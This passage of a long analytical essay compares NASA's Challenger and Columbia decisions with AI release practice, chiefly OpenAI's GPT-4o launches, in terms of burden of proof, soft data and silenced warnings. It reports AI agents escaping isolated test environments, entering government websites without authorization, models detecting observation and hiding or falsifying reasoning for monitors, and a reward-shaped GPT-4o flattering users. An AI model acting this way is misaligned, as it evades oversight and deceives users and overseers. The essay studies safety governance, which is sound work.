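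On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier and were told that testing had to keep to schedule, which suggests a simpler explanation. OpenAI's August post mentions no such exchange. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since the executives who heard a warning may not be the leaders who handled the July outage, and a general warning about testing is different from a report that agents had reached the internet.

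If the newspaper's report is right, in part of this case executives heard a warning and overruled it. In normalization, the people who might have objected come to share the accepted view, but here two employees still thought the risk was too high, and someone with more authority decided that the schedule mattered more. The explicit reference to the schedule also distinguishes this case from the culture of production as Vaughan described it. Where that culture is strong, the pressure hardly needs stating. An engineer told investigators after the Challenger accident that no one has to tell you the schedule is important when colleagues are working evenings and weekends. If an executive has to tell an employee that testing must stay on schedule, the employee hasn't accepted the compromise.

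The Challenger investigation is a reason to be careful with this explanation too. The Commission thought managers had ignored their engineers for years, and it had memos that appeared to prove this. Vaughan found that the memos meant something different to the people who wrote and read them. She could learn this because the Commission had forced NASA to hand over its files. The outside researchers OpenAI brought in from METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' alignment, so most of what is public about the staff's decisions comes from the company or from journalists. The two employees' original messages, with their dates, would show how specific the warning was and what the executives could have understood from it.

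Both accounts can also be true of the same organization at different times. NASA's people accepted the erosion together for years, and then some engineers objected the night before the launch and were overruled. At OpenAI the order may have been reversed, so that an early objection failed and later staff took the testing schedule as given. This is speculation, but it would explain why on-call staff saw no need to stop a test when others at the company were worried about its tests.

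A practice older than the incident may be a better example of normalization. OpenAI ran the evaluation without the monitoring and other protections it used for its products, because they interfere with measuring what the models can do. Lemieux and Abouzeid noted that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute also ran cyber evaluations without product safeguards, and that models in both sets of tests took harmful or unsanctioned actions involving real systems. Three organizations had therefore accepted the same exception, for a good technical reason. NASA at least required a manager to sign a waiver for each flight, whereas OpenAI's post describes no comparable sign-off for running an evaluation without its usual monitors.

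## Who has to prove what before a release

A manager who has to sign a waiver must give a reason for going ahead, but if no signature is required, work continues until someone gives a good enough reason to stop. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because neither side can prove much and the decision goes against whichever side has to prove its case.

The burden of proof is the rule, written or unwritten, that determines whether people must show that work is safe before it can proceed or show that it is dangerous before it can be stopped. The standard of proof is a separate matter of how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and its experts can only put the chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Neither side can prove its case, because the risk could be ten times the limit or a hundredth of it. With the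 same evidence and the same limit, the company delays the release if the burden is on the people who want to launch, and goes ahead if it is on the people who want to wait. The burden stops mattering only when the whole range falls on one side of the limit, and experts on a new technology can rarely narrow the range that far.

NASA's written rules required proof that a shuttle was safe to fly. Before each flight, every contractor had to certify in writing that its part was ready. On the night before Challenger's last launch, the burden shifted in under three hours to proving that the launch was unsafe, although nobody changed the rules or proposed changing them.

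### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

According to testimony collected by the Presidential Commission, engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah learned on the afternoon before the launch that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. A later forecast put it at about 26°F at launch time. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, asked his colleagues to recommend a minimum launch temperature and told them that engineers, not program managers, should make the decision. In a first call that evening, Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon of the next day.

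The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time and linked Utah, the launch site and the Marshall Space Flight Center. Roger Boisjoly, who had warned his management about the seals the previous July, argued that cold would harden the rubber rings and slow their sealing. He later compared the problem to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. His main evidence was the January 1985 flight, the coldest so far at 53°F. More soot had passed a seal on that flight than on any other. Someone on the line pointed out that soot had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F. Asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

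Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the company's conclusion that the shuttle should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Up to this point, those who wanted to launch had to show that it was safe, as the rules required.

NASA's managers objected to the recommendation. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled by it, but said he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, argued that no launch rule covered the joint's temperature, that the shuttle had flown 24 times without such a rule, and that Thiokol was trying to create one on the eve of a launch. He said the next launch might have to wait until April with a 53-degree limit.

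Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each gave up when he saw he was not getting through. According to Boisjoly, Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, made the decision among themselves. Lund and Mason remembered this as a calm discussion of the facts that ended in a judgement call.

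At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a new recommendation. Thiokol was still concerned about the cold, but called its data inconclusive and recommended launching. The managers reasoned that a primary ring could erode three times as deeply as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the second ring would be in position if the first one failed. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the argument.

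### How the burden moved

Lund told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly. At that evening's meeting, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he did not notice the change until several days later. Boisjoly quoted a colleague who had described the meeting in almost the same way. Lund had reversed his position and Boisjoly had not, so their agreement is strong evidence that the burden of proof shifted.

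Early in the evening, Thiokol wanted to wait because it did not know what would happen below 53°F. After the caucus it still did not know, but it recommended launching because the evidence was "inconclusive", which now meant that nobody had shown the cold to be dangerous. Mason had cited tests in which rings with large cuts still sealed, but no one had obtained new data on temperature. NASA's formal rule had not changed either. Hardy had said that he would respect a refusal, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its first answer.

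Hardy thought the questioning had been no different from that in many earlier reviews. He may well have been right, and that could explain how the burden of proof shifted without anyone intending it. At most NASA reviews the contractor recommended flying, and hard questions about its data made the flight safer, but when a contractor recommended waiting, the same kind of questioning favoured launching.

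Mulloy also had some technical grounds for doubt. Besides the soot at 75°F, he cited two tests in which O-rings had sealed at 30°F, although the engineers had run these in a test device, not a real joint. He denied that NASA had ordered Thiokol to reconsider, but McDonald testified to the Presidential Commission that the company "was directed to reassess all the data". McDonald could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor had to withstand. Even if 53°F was too strict, that didn't show that the joint would be safe at 31°F, the temperature it eventually reached.

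The Commission went further and concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. It is hard to establish who was right about the motive, but a manager who gave no thought to the contract could also have reversed the decision because he accepted that the doubters had to prove their case.

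### What the flight record could have shown

The doubters had better evidence than they knew. According to the Presidential Commission, the managers looked only at the flights on which heat had damaged or passed a seal. There had been seven, counting the joints between booster segments, at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, and they showed no obvious pattern. The 17 flights without damage change the picture:

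| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 | 15% |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. That slightly overstates the case, because the line between cold and warm flights was drawn after looking at the results. All four cold flights also came after NASA had raised the pressure of its leak check, and the higher pressure was probably harming the seals as well. Even so, nobody who saw the full record could have said that temperature appeared irrelevant. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever done this analysis.

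Statisticians who later modelled the 23 earlier launches with usable data estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, against about 2% at 60°F. Because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch, the 13% estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. But waiting for 60°F weather would have cut the estimated risk by more than four-fifths, and Thiokol had first suggested waiting only until the afternoon.

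None of this would have met the standard Boisjoly felt NASA was applying, proof "beyond a shadow of a doubt". At the hearings, a commissioner pointed out that Boisjoly could never have proved the seals would all fail, because five of Challenger's six joints held. The burden of proof also determines who has to do the analysis, and by when. If NASA's managers had needed to show that 31°F was safe, they would have had to go through the flight history themselves or postpone. Instead, a few engineers had one evening to show that it was unsafe, and they were still writing their charts by hand as the call approached.

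### Engineers, managers and the odds of losing a shuttle

Managers and engineers at NASA also held very different beliefs about how dangerous the shuttle was. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. He compared these estimates with the record of earlier solid rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought mature designs built with special care might get the rate below 1 in 100.

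Twenty-four safe flights could not settle this disagreement, because even if the engineers were right, the chance of 24 successes in a row was about 79%. The run looked to managers like a good record, but both sides should have expected it. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, about 1 in 68.

However, engineers also disagreed among themselves, and some were much less cautious than others. For the shuttle's main engines, Marshall's engineers estimated a failure probability of 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, which is closer to management's 1 in 100,000. Feynman did not explain why. The Rocketdyne engineers may have known their product better, or they may have been too close to it to judge it objectively.

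He also objected to the kind of reasoning that Thiokol's managers relied on in the caucus. When erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed, officials had called that a safety factor of three. He argued that a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor at all, because the designers did not expect any crack. Requiring proof of safety means that someone must explain why the crack is there, even if nobody can prove danger by showing that it will go further.

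### GPT-4o in 2024 and 2025

AI developers also have written rules that put the burden of proof on those who say a model is safe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Two months after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that safety staff had felt pressed to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that they were squeezed into a single week, but that this was enough time to complete them. A spokeswoman said that the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

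All of these statements can be true. The staff could have run every required test and still have had to show that the model was unsafe, rather than that it was safe, because once a company has set the date and planned the launch party, a test is a last chance to find a reason to stop. An ambiguous result that would justify two more weeks of work in a research project then has to justify cancelling a launch. No catastrophe followed GPT-4o's release, which is somewhat reassuring but is weak evidence that the process was sound, just as 24 safe flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

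The account of a later update to the same model comes from OpenAI itself, not from anonymous sources. On 25 April 2025 the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. It started withdrawing the update three days later. On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the automated evaluations had looked good and a small group of trial users had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, who talk to each model before release, had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had not identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it. The company had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

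The favourable numbers were less independent than they looked. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had helped make the model more flattering. It then relied partly on users' reactions to judge the result. People tend to like flattery, so a trial that measures whether they like a model will not reveal that it flatters them too much. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval or on a test someone had already thought to write.

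### Why a concern without a number loses

The health researchers Graham Martin, Lorna McKee and Mary Dixon-Woods (2015) call this kind of evidence "soft data", meaning information that is hard to capture, classify or count. They interviewed 107 senior managers and clinicians in the English National Health Service about how they learned of problems with quality and safety. They used the term "soft intelligence" for seeking out and interpreting soft data to produce knowledge that people can act on. For example, a nurse's remark that a ward doesn't feel right is soft data, and it becomes soft intelligence when someone goes to the ward to find out what she means.

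Interviewees had little doubt that such information was valuable, particularly for exposing problems that the official measures missed, but they struggled to use it. Some collected comments until they had enough to count, which turned the comments into another metric and lost the unusual early remarks that only one person had made. Others used patients' stories to illustrate what the figures already showed. The researchers recommended using soft data to challenge an organization's assumptions, and acknowledged that this would be uncomfortable.

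Boisjoly and OpenAI's testers both noticed something through long familiarity with the technology, and both faced people who had figures. A manager can put a number on a chart and use it afterwards to defend a decision. People weigh a feeling against the number as if it were weaker evidence of the same kind, when it may be evidence that the number measures the wrong thing. This disadvantage falls mostly on safety staff, because people usually notice a new kind of failure as an odd impression before anyone has built a test for it.

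Unease is often mistaken, though, and a company that stopped whenever an experienced employee felt uncomfortable would release very little. People who raise such concerns may also be defending their own taste. It seems more sensible to let a credible but unquantified concern shift the burden of proof for a limited time, until someone has run a test aimed at it. The delay would have been short in both cases. Thiokol wanted to wait until the afternoon, and OpenAI could have spent some days asking its testers what felt wrong. OpenAI drew a similar lesson in May 2025, when it committed to blocking launches over qualitative signals even if its other measures looked good.

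Some evidence suggests that concerns can now stop a release at OpenAI. In September 2026 the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. The decision is consistent with a rule that a model must be shown to be safe before release, since OpenAI delayed the model for falling short of a standard and nobody had to prove that it would cause harm. But OpenAI was under scrutiny that gave it unusual reasons to be cautious. It had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorization, and it announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President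 Trump.

### The case for learning by release

Product staff have a serious argument for putting the burden on those who want to wait. OpenAI calls the policy iterative deployment, and the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Some risks appear only when large numbers of people use a model.
2. If each new model is only a little more capable than the last, the harm from any one release will be small and reversible.
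3. The developer will notice the harm and correct it.
4. What it learns will apply to the next, more capable model.
5. Waiting has costs of its own, because people go without the benefits, society has less time to adapt, and less careful competitors set the pace.
6. So a developer should release a model unless it has strong evidence of danger.

The claim that some risks appear only in use is well supported, because no testing team can imagine everything that hundreds of millions of people will try. However, the GPT-4o update is a weaker example than it seems, because OpenAI's own testers had partly noticed the problem before it reached users and did some harm. A developer learns the most from a release when it has already learned what it can in less harmful ways.

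Only some kinds of harm stay small and reversible. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering update within days because the model ran on its own computers. It could not have recalled the model if people had already downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), or undone an attack that someone had planned with the model's help. The steps between models also have to actually be small, and a developer may not know how large a step is until after taking it.

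The harm is harder to notice when the people affected enjoy the product, or when the damage is spread over many conversations that each look harmless. AI developers can monitor use directly, so they have far better information about their products than companies in most other industries. This helps only if someone is looking for the right thing, and in April 2025 nobody at OpenAI was measuring flattery.

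The O-ring record is a good reason to doubt that lessons from weaker models automatically apply to stronger ones. Twenty safe or nearly safe flights in mild weather provided little evidence about the safety of a launch near freezing. Similarly, a long, harmless record with models that could not break out of a test environment provides little evidence about the safety of one that can. Experience with weaker models transfers best when the developer understands why they were safe.

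The best part of the argument is that waiting can do harm, which safety staff sometimes discuss as if it were only financial. People can die when a medical tool is delayed, and a public that meets powerful AI all at once may cope worse than one that has had years of practice. The point about competitors is weaker, because every developer can make it about the others, with the result that none of them waits.

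Someone can accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion. The premises support releasing models in small, monitored, reversible steps, but they don't show that doubters should have to prove danger before each step. In March 2025, Miles Brundage criticized OpenAI's use of this argument in its account of GPT-2, an early text generator that the company had released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. OpenAI had come to see that caution as out of proportion. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that the staged approach had itself been gradual release, and that it was reasonable given what people knew at the time. A developer can learn from releasing models and still bear the burden of showing that they are safe, provided that it says beforehand what result would make it stop.

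### Models that employees think no one should release

By November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about whether their companies could ever release some of the models they had already built. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed the most capable internal models could be released safely to the public. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. The sources were anonymous and "many" is not a count, so the article shows a serious dispute but not how the staff as a whole divided.

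The employees' technical worry affects what a developer can prove. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) reports that Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, said in September that models were increasingly able to tell when people were watching them. Mills' sources added that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a misleading version of it for their monitors. An O-ring behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it. If a model does not, passing a test is weaker evidence of safety, and a developer required to prove safety may be unable to. That requirement would then amount to a ban until somebody invents better tests, while requiring proof of danger would allow almost anything, because the same tests would be equally bad at showing harm.

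In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something close to a conditional ban. He recommended that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. He expected new abilities to appear as perplexity fell further and wrote that he did not know what they would be. He proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a concrete milestone. Under such a rule, uncertainty is a reason to wait, as it was for Thiokol's engineers before the caucus. However, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece, so a simple comparison is misleading.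 Sam Altman publicly praised the proposal, so the divide at OpenAI was not simply between leaders arguing for speed and staff arguing for restraint.

Both companies replied to the article, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Days earlier, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate safeguards for models in research, in internal use and in public use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the company now monitored all internal use of models with access to tools, because it had learned from the Hugging Face incident that isolated test environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

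Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility started in training and covered its own use of its models, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more security work. The Hugging Face incident supports the spokesperson's point. That point also weakens the case of employees who would settle for internal use, since a model used internally can do harm without a planned launch to prompt a debate. But it doesn't show that release would be any safer, and employees who want to stop training new models could also cite it.

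## Why warnings fail to reach the people who decide

A rule about the burden of proof helps only if the person making the decision hears the argument. The officials with final authority over Challenger's last launch never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected to it.

A warning can fail in three ways: someone sees a danger and says nothing, the message gets lost or watered down before it reaches the top, or it reaches the top and makes no impression. All three may feel like "nobody listened" to the people involved, but they need different remedies. Encouraging staff to speak up won't stop messages from disappearing between departments, and a better reporting system won't sway an executive who has already decided. NASA's loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 involved all three failures, and investigators reconstructed the events almost hour by hour.

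### The foam strike on Columbia

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the foam breached one of the reinforced carbon panels that protected the wing's front edge. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air got in through the hole and melted the wing from inside. Columbia broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land, and all seven astronauts died.

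Foam had hit shuttles before. In October 2002 a piece struck a booster, and managers approved the next flight with few questions. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team responsible for Columbia's flight, had attended that review. During Columbia's mission she reread the reasoning and emailed her boss that it "was lousy then and still is". But she was mainly worried about whether the same reasoning could justify the next launch, which she would help manage in about a month.

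Engineers reviewing film of the launch noticed the strike the next day. No camera had a clear view of the damage, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Over five days, NASA and contractor staff asked for pictures through three channels.

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the group reviewing the launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle program manager | On 22 January Hale asked the Defense Department to start planning |
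| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, a NASA manager | Austin asked the Defense Department what a request would involve |
| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, for the engineers analysing the strike | Paul Shack, a NASA engineering manager | Shack replied the next day that the program was not asking for outside images |

On the morning of 22 January Austin told Ham what he and Hale had done. She called several managers to find out who wanted the pictures and whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. They all said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers who were analysing the strike. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

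While the investigators were still writing their report, Wald and Schwartz (2003) wrote in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* that Ham, the leader of the mission management team, had not known about any of the three requests for images. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that she knew somebody had asked and that she stopped the request. Ham said publicly that she didn't know the analysts wanted the images.

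The analysts misunderstood her in turn. They took the cancellation as a final answer to their own request, but she had partly been reacting to the earlier one from the film reviewers. A contractor manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. To prove they needed pictures, they had to show that the damage might be severe, which they couldn't do without pictures. As on the eve of the Challenger launch, the people who were worried had to prove the danger, but this time managers had also refused them the evidence they needed to do it.

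### The email Rodney Rocha did not send

Rocha was NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection and NASA's co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team. On 19 January he emailed a manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, and never got an answer. Two days later he asked Shack, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" After the refusal, he drafted an email calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". In it he cited the instruction on NASA's safety posters to say so if something wasn't safe. He printed the draft and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

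Rocha had already raised his concern by asking for the images in writing. Spaceflight Now reported that the draft listed 14 recipients and that, according to a handwritten note, engineers and managers had discussed its contents aloud. But he withheld the strongest version of his concern, which would have been the hardest for a manager to set aside or forget.

On 23 January Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the images through her own department. Rocha had kept quiet the day before out of respect for rank. This time he declined because he thought managers who had already said no were unlikely to change their minds without definitive data.

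Rocha's warning was a request to look at the shuttle. He never claimed that it was doomed, and by 26 January he had accepted the team's analysis and was telling his managers that the last case studied posed no danger to the flight. An organization can easily drop a request to look, because nobody is predicting a disaster.

### How the uncertainty disappeared

Boeing's engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will dig into the shuttle's heat tiles, based on the debris's size, density and speed and the tile's strength. Engineers had tested Crater on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but this piece of foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times larger. Within the tested range, Crater predicted more damage than occurred, so engineers called it conservative. Nobody knew how accurate it was outside that range.

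The Crater formula predicted damage deeper than the tiles themselves. The engineers discounted this result because the formula had overestimated damage in small tests and ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. For the carbon panels, they used a similar formula based on tests with ice, which predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. One of their scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees, but they judged that it would not break through because foam is lighter than ice. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but did not consult more experienced colleagues in California. The engineers had therefore weakened the warning before it reached any manager.

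On 24 January the team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. One slide had the heading "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The foam was much larger than the test pieces, 640 times by the team's estimate at the time, but this appeared at the bottom of the slide. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, later suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a better heading. The team had considered adding a slide saying it wanted images, but dropped the idea.

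An hour later McCormack summarised the 40-minute briefing for Ham's team in about three minutes, without the slides. He said "obviously there is a lot of uncertainty in all this", but Ham, who was chairing, responded to the conclusion. She reasoned that if the heat would not burn through, there was no catastrophic damage, only tiles to replace after landing. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the foam strike. Better communication would have done little here, because McCormack had mentioned the uncertainty and Ham did not pursue it.

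Part of the explanation may be that Ham thought the information was useless. According to personal notes that investigators obtained, she said that even if the pictures showed something, "we couldn't do anything about it". NASA found after the accident that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of serious damage within the first week. Atlantis could have been ready by 10 February, and Columbia's crew could have kept their air breathable until the 15th. Nobody checked this during the flight, and the belief that nothing could be done made managers less interested in finding out whether anything was wrong.

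### Structural secrecy

Diane Vaughan, who had written the main study of the Challenger decision, joined the staff of the Columbia investigation. Her *System Effects* defines structural secrecy as the way an organization's structure, and people's dependence on others for information, hide how serious a problem is from those responsible for oversight. She contrasted it with individual secrecy, in which someone tries to keep bad news from the top. Everyone at NASA knew that foam came off the tank. But senior officials relied on the project groups to tell them how dangerous it was, and each level of review built on the conclusions of the level below.

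Several parts of the Columbia story fit this definition:

- The Debris Assessment Team sent its request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers saw it as something engineers would like to have, not as an operational need.
- NASA did not give the team the official status that its procedures called for, so no shuttle manager was responsible for directing it.
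- Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good military images were, yet managers decided that the images would not be worth the trouble.

None of these required anyone to hide anything. But structural secrecy explains only why information does not reach people who aren't looking for it. Ham was trying to find out who wanted the pictures, and the team studying the wing was an obvious place to ask. After the accident, managers said that engineers with a safety concern had been obliged to raise it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that leaders had a corresponding and perhaps greater obligation to give engineers ways to raise concerns.

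In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, structural secrecy may explain why news of the late-May sighting of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. It is also possible that the team kept the sighting to itself, or that a manager heard about it and dismissed it.

### Fear and futility

The best-known research on why people stay silent is management scholar Amy Edmondson's work on psychological safety, which she defined in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) as team members' shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or disagreeing with the boss. She studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by asking for feedback and discussing errors, and this learning was linked to better performance. Because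 the study observed teams without intervening, it is stronger evidence of an association than of a cause.

Psychological safety does not mean that a team is friendly or undemanding. According to Psych Safety's summary of *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson distinguished it from group cohesiveness, which can suppress disagreement. A close-knit alignment team could therefore be pleasant to work in, yet its members could still find it hard to say that the team's favourite method doesn't work.

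Her idea grew out of a hospital study. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* recounts that she expected units with better leadership and relationships to make fewer medication errors. Across eight units, she instead found more detected errors where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. She concluded that the detected rate depended on both how many errors people made and how willing they were to report them.

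Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes how differently wards of the same hospital treated mistakes. In the stricter ones, nurse managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made an error said she had felt "like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the more open ones, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Edmondson called the effect local to groups of roughly four to 20 people, so a company-wide average could hide a team where nobody dares to speak up.

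Eight units are very few, and detected errors alone cannot show that the well-led units made fewer mistakes. Later research gives some support to the idea that they did. In the review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, four of six studies linked positive attitudes to safety with fewer medication errors, though much of this evidence came from nurses' own reports. Openness may raise the share of errors that people report while lowering the number they make. A fall in the number of concerns raised at an AI developer therefore cannot, by itself, show whether its models are safer or its employees are more cautious about raising concerns.

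Psychological safety within a team is also not enough to get a warning out of it. Members of Columbia's Debris Assessment Team agreed that they needed images and discussed this freely among themselves, but they went quiet in front of other people. Some told investigators that colleagues and managers might ridicule them for raising contrary views about the mission's safety.

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), a theoretical paper with no new data, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that whole organizations go quiet when employees share a belief that speaking up about problems is dangerous and not worth the effort. They traced this belief to managers who fear negative feedback, assume they know best, and treat agreement as a sign of a healthy organization.

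Employees may stay silent because they fear punishment or because they think speaking up is pointless. Those who are afraid need protection, and may speak if they can do so anonymously or if their manager has reacted well to bad news before. Those who think it is pointless need to see that someone read their last concern and either acted on it or explained why not. An anonymous reporting line can reduce fear but increase the sense of futility, since the person who used it may never hear what happened. Protection from punishment alone would not have given Rocha the reply he needed to his first email, or the reason he needed on 23 January to think that a better argument could change the decision.

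There is less evidence on how to create either condition. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies published between 2006 and June 2026. Most linked psychological safety to better results, such as higher productivity and software quality. Many recommended ways to strengthen it, but few showed that these worked or lasted.

### What staff who test AI models report

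People who look for problems in AI products often have little standing in the company. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work close to it, including company employees, outsourced testers, product managers and university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been doing this work for less than a year. Senior evaluators at a frontier developer may have far more influence, so the findings don't transfer directly to them. But the findings describe a risk for any company that relies on junior staff or contractors to find dangers, because their warnings would have to pass up through several layers before anyone could act on them.

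Ren and colleagues found that companies marginalized vulnerable red-teamers and that some subtler risks to users stayed invisible until after release. They attributed much of this to organizational resistance and inertia. They also drew on a distinction between two kinds of "decoupling". In one, a company adopts a safety policy but doesn't carry it out. In the other, it carries out the policy faithfully but the work doesn't achieve its purpose, as when red-teaming becomes a formality. The second is harder to notice because the company still runs the tests and writes the reports. In a survey they cite, 98% of leading experts on AGI agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment and bring in outside red teams, so disagreement in principle is not the obstacle.

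The ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* described something closer to fear. According to Ren and colleagues' summary of the study, individuals bore the risk of raising an ethical concern, particularly workers from marginalized backgrounds. Reorganizations made matters worse by breaking up relationships and erasing the organization's memory. An ethics worker who has spent a year learning which product manager will take a concern seriously loses that way of raising concerns when the manager moves, even if the organization chart shows a new reporting line.

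Low status can also weaken a warning that someone does voice. Ren and colleagues cite research by Widder and colleagues, who described AI ethics duties as low-status "chores" that often went to women and other underrepresented team members. At NASA, one request for images came from the Kennedy Space Center, which had less prestige in the shuttle program than the Johnson Space Center. A tile expert with good connections to the program's managers persuaded them that the strike was a maintenance matter, although he was not an expert on the carbon panels.

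These studies explain how concerns fail to reach decision-makers, but not how often this happens. Interview studies rely on volunteers, who may be more frustrated than their colleagues, and none of the studies measured how many employees at leading AI developers had held back a concern in the past year. A survey to measure this would need separate questions about fear of speaking up and the belief that it is futile, because a company could score well on one and badly on the other.

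### What OpenAI's board did not know

At NASA, information mostly failed to get from engineers up to managers, and former OpenAI directors say it also failed to get from the chief executive, Sam Altman, to the board that supervised him. Some of their evidence comes from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman, OpenAI and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, which went to trial in California in April 2026. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. Musk also owns a competitor, so his lawyers had a strong reason to make OpenAI's failures of disclosure look as bad as possible.

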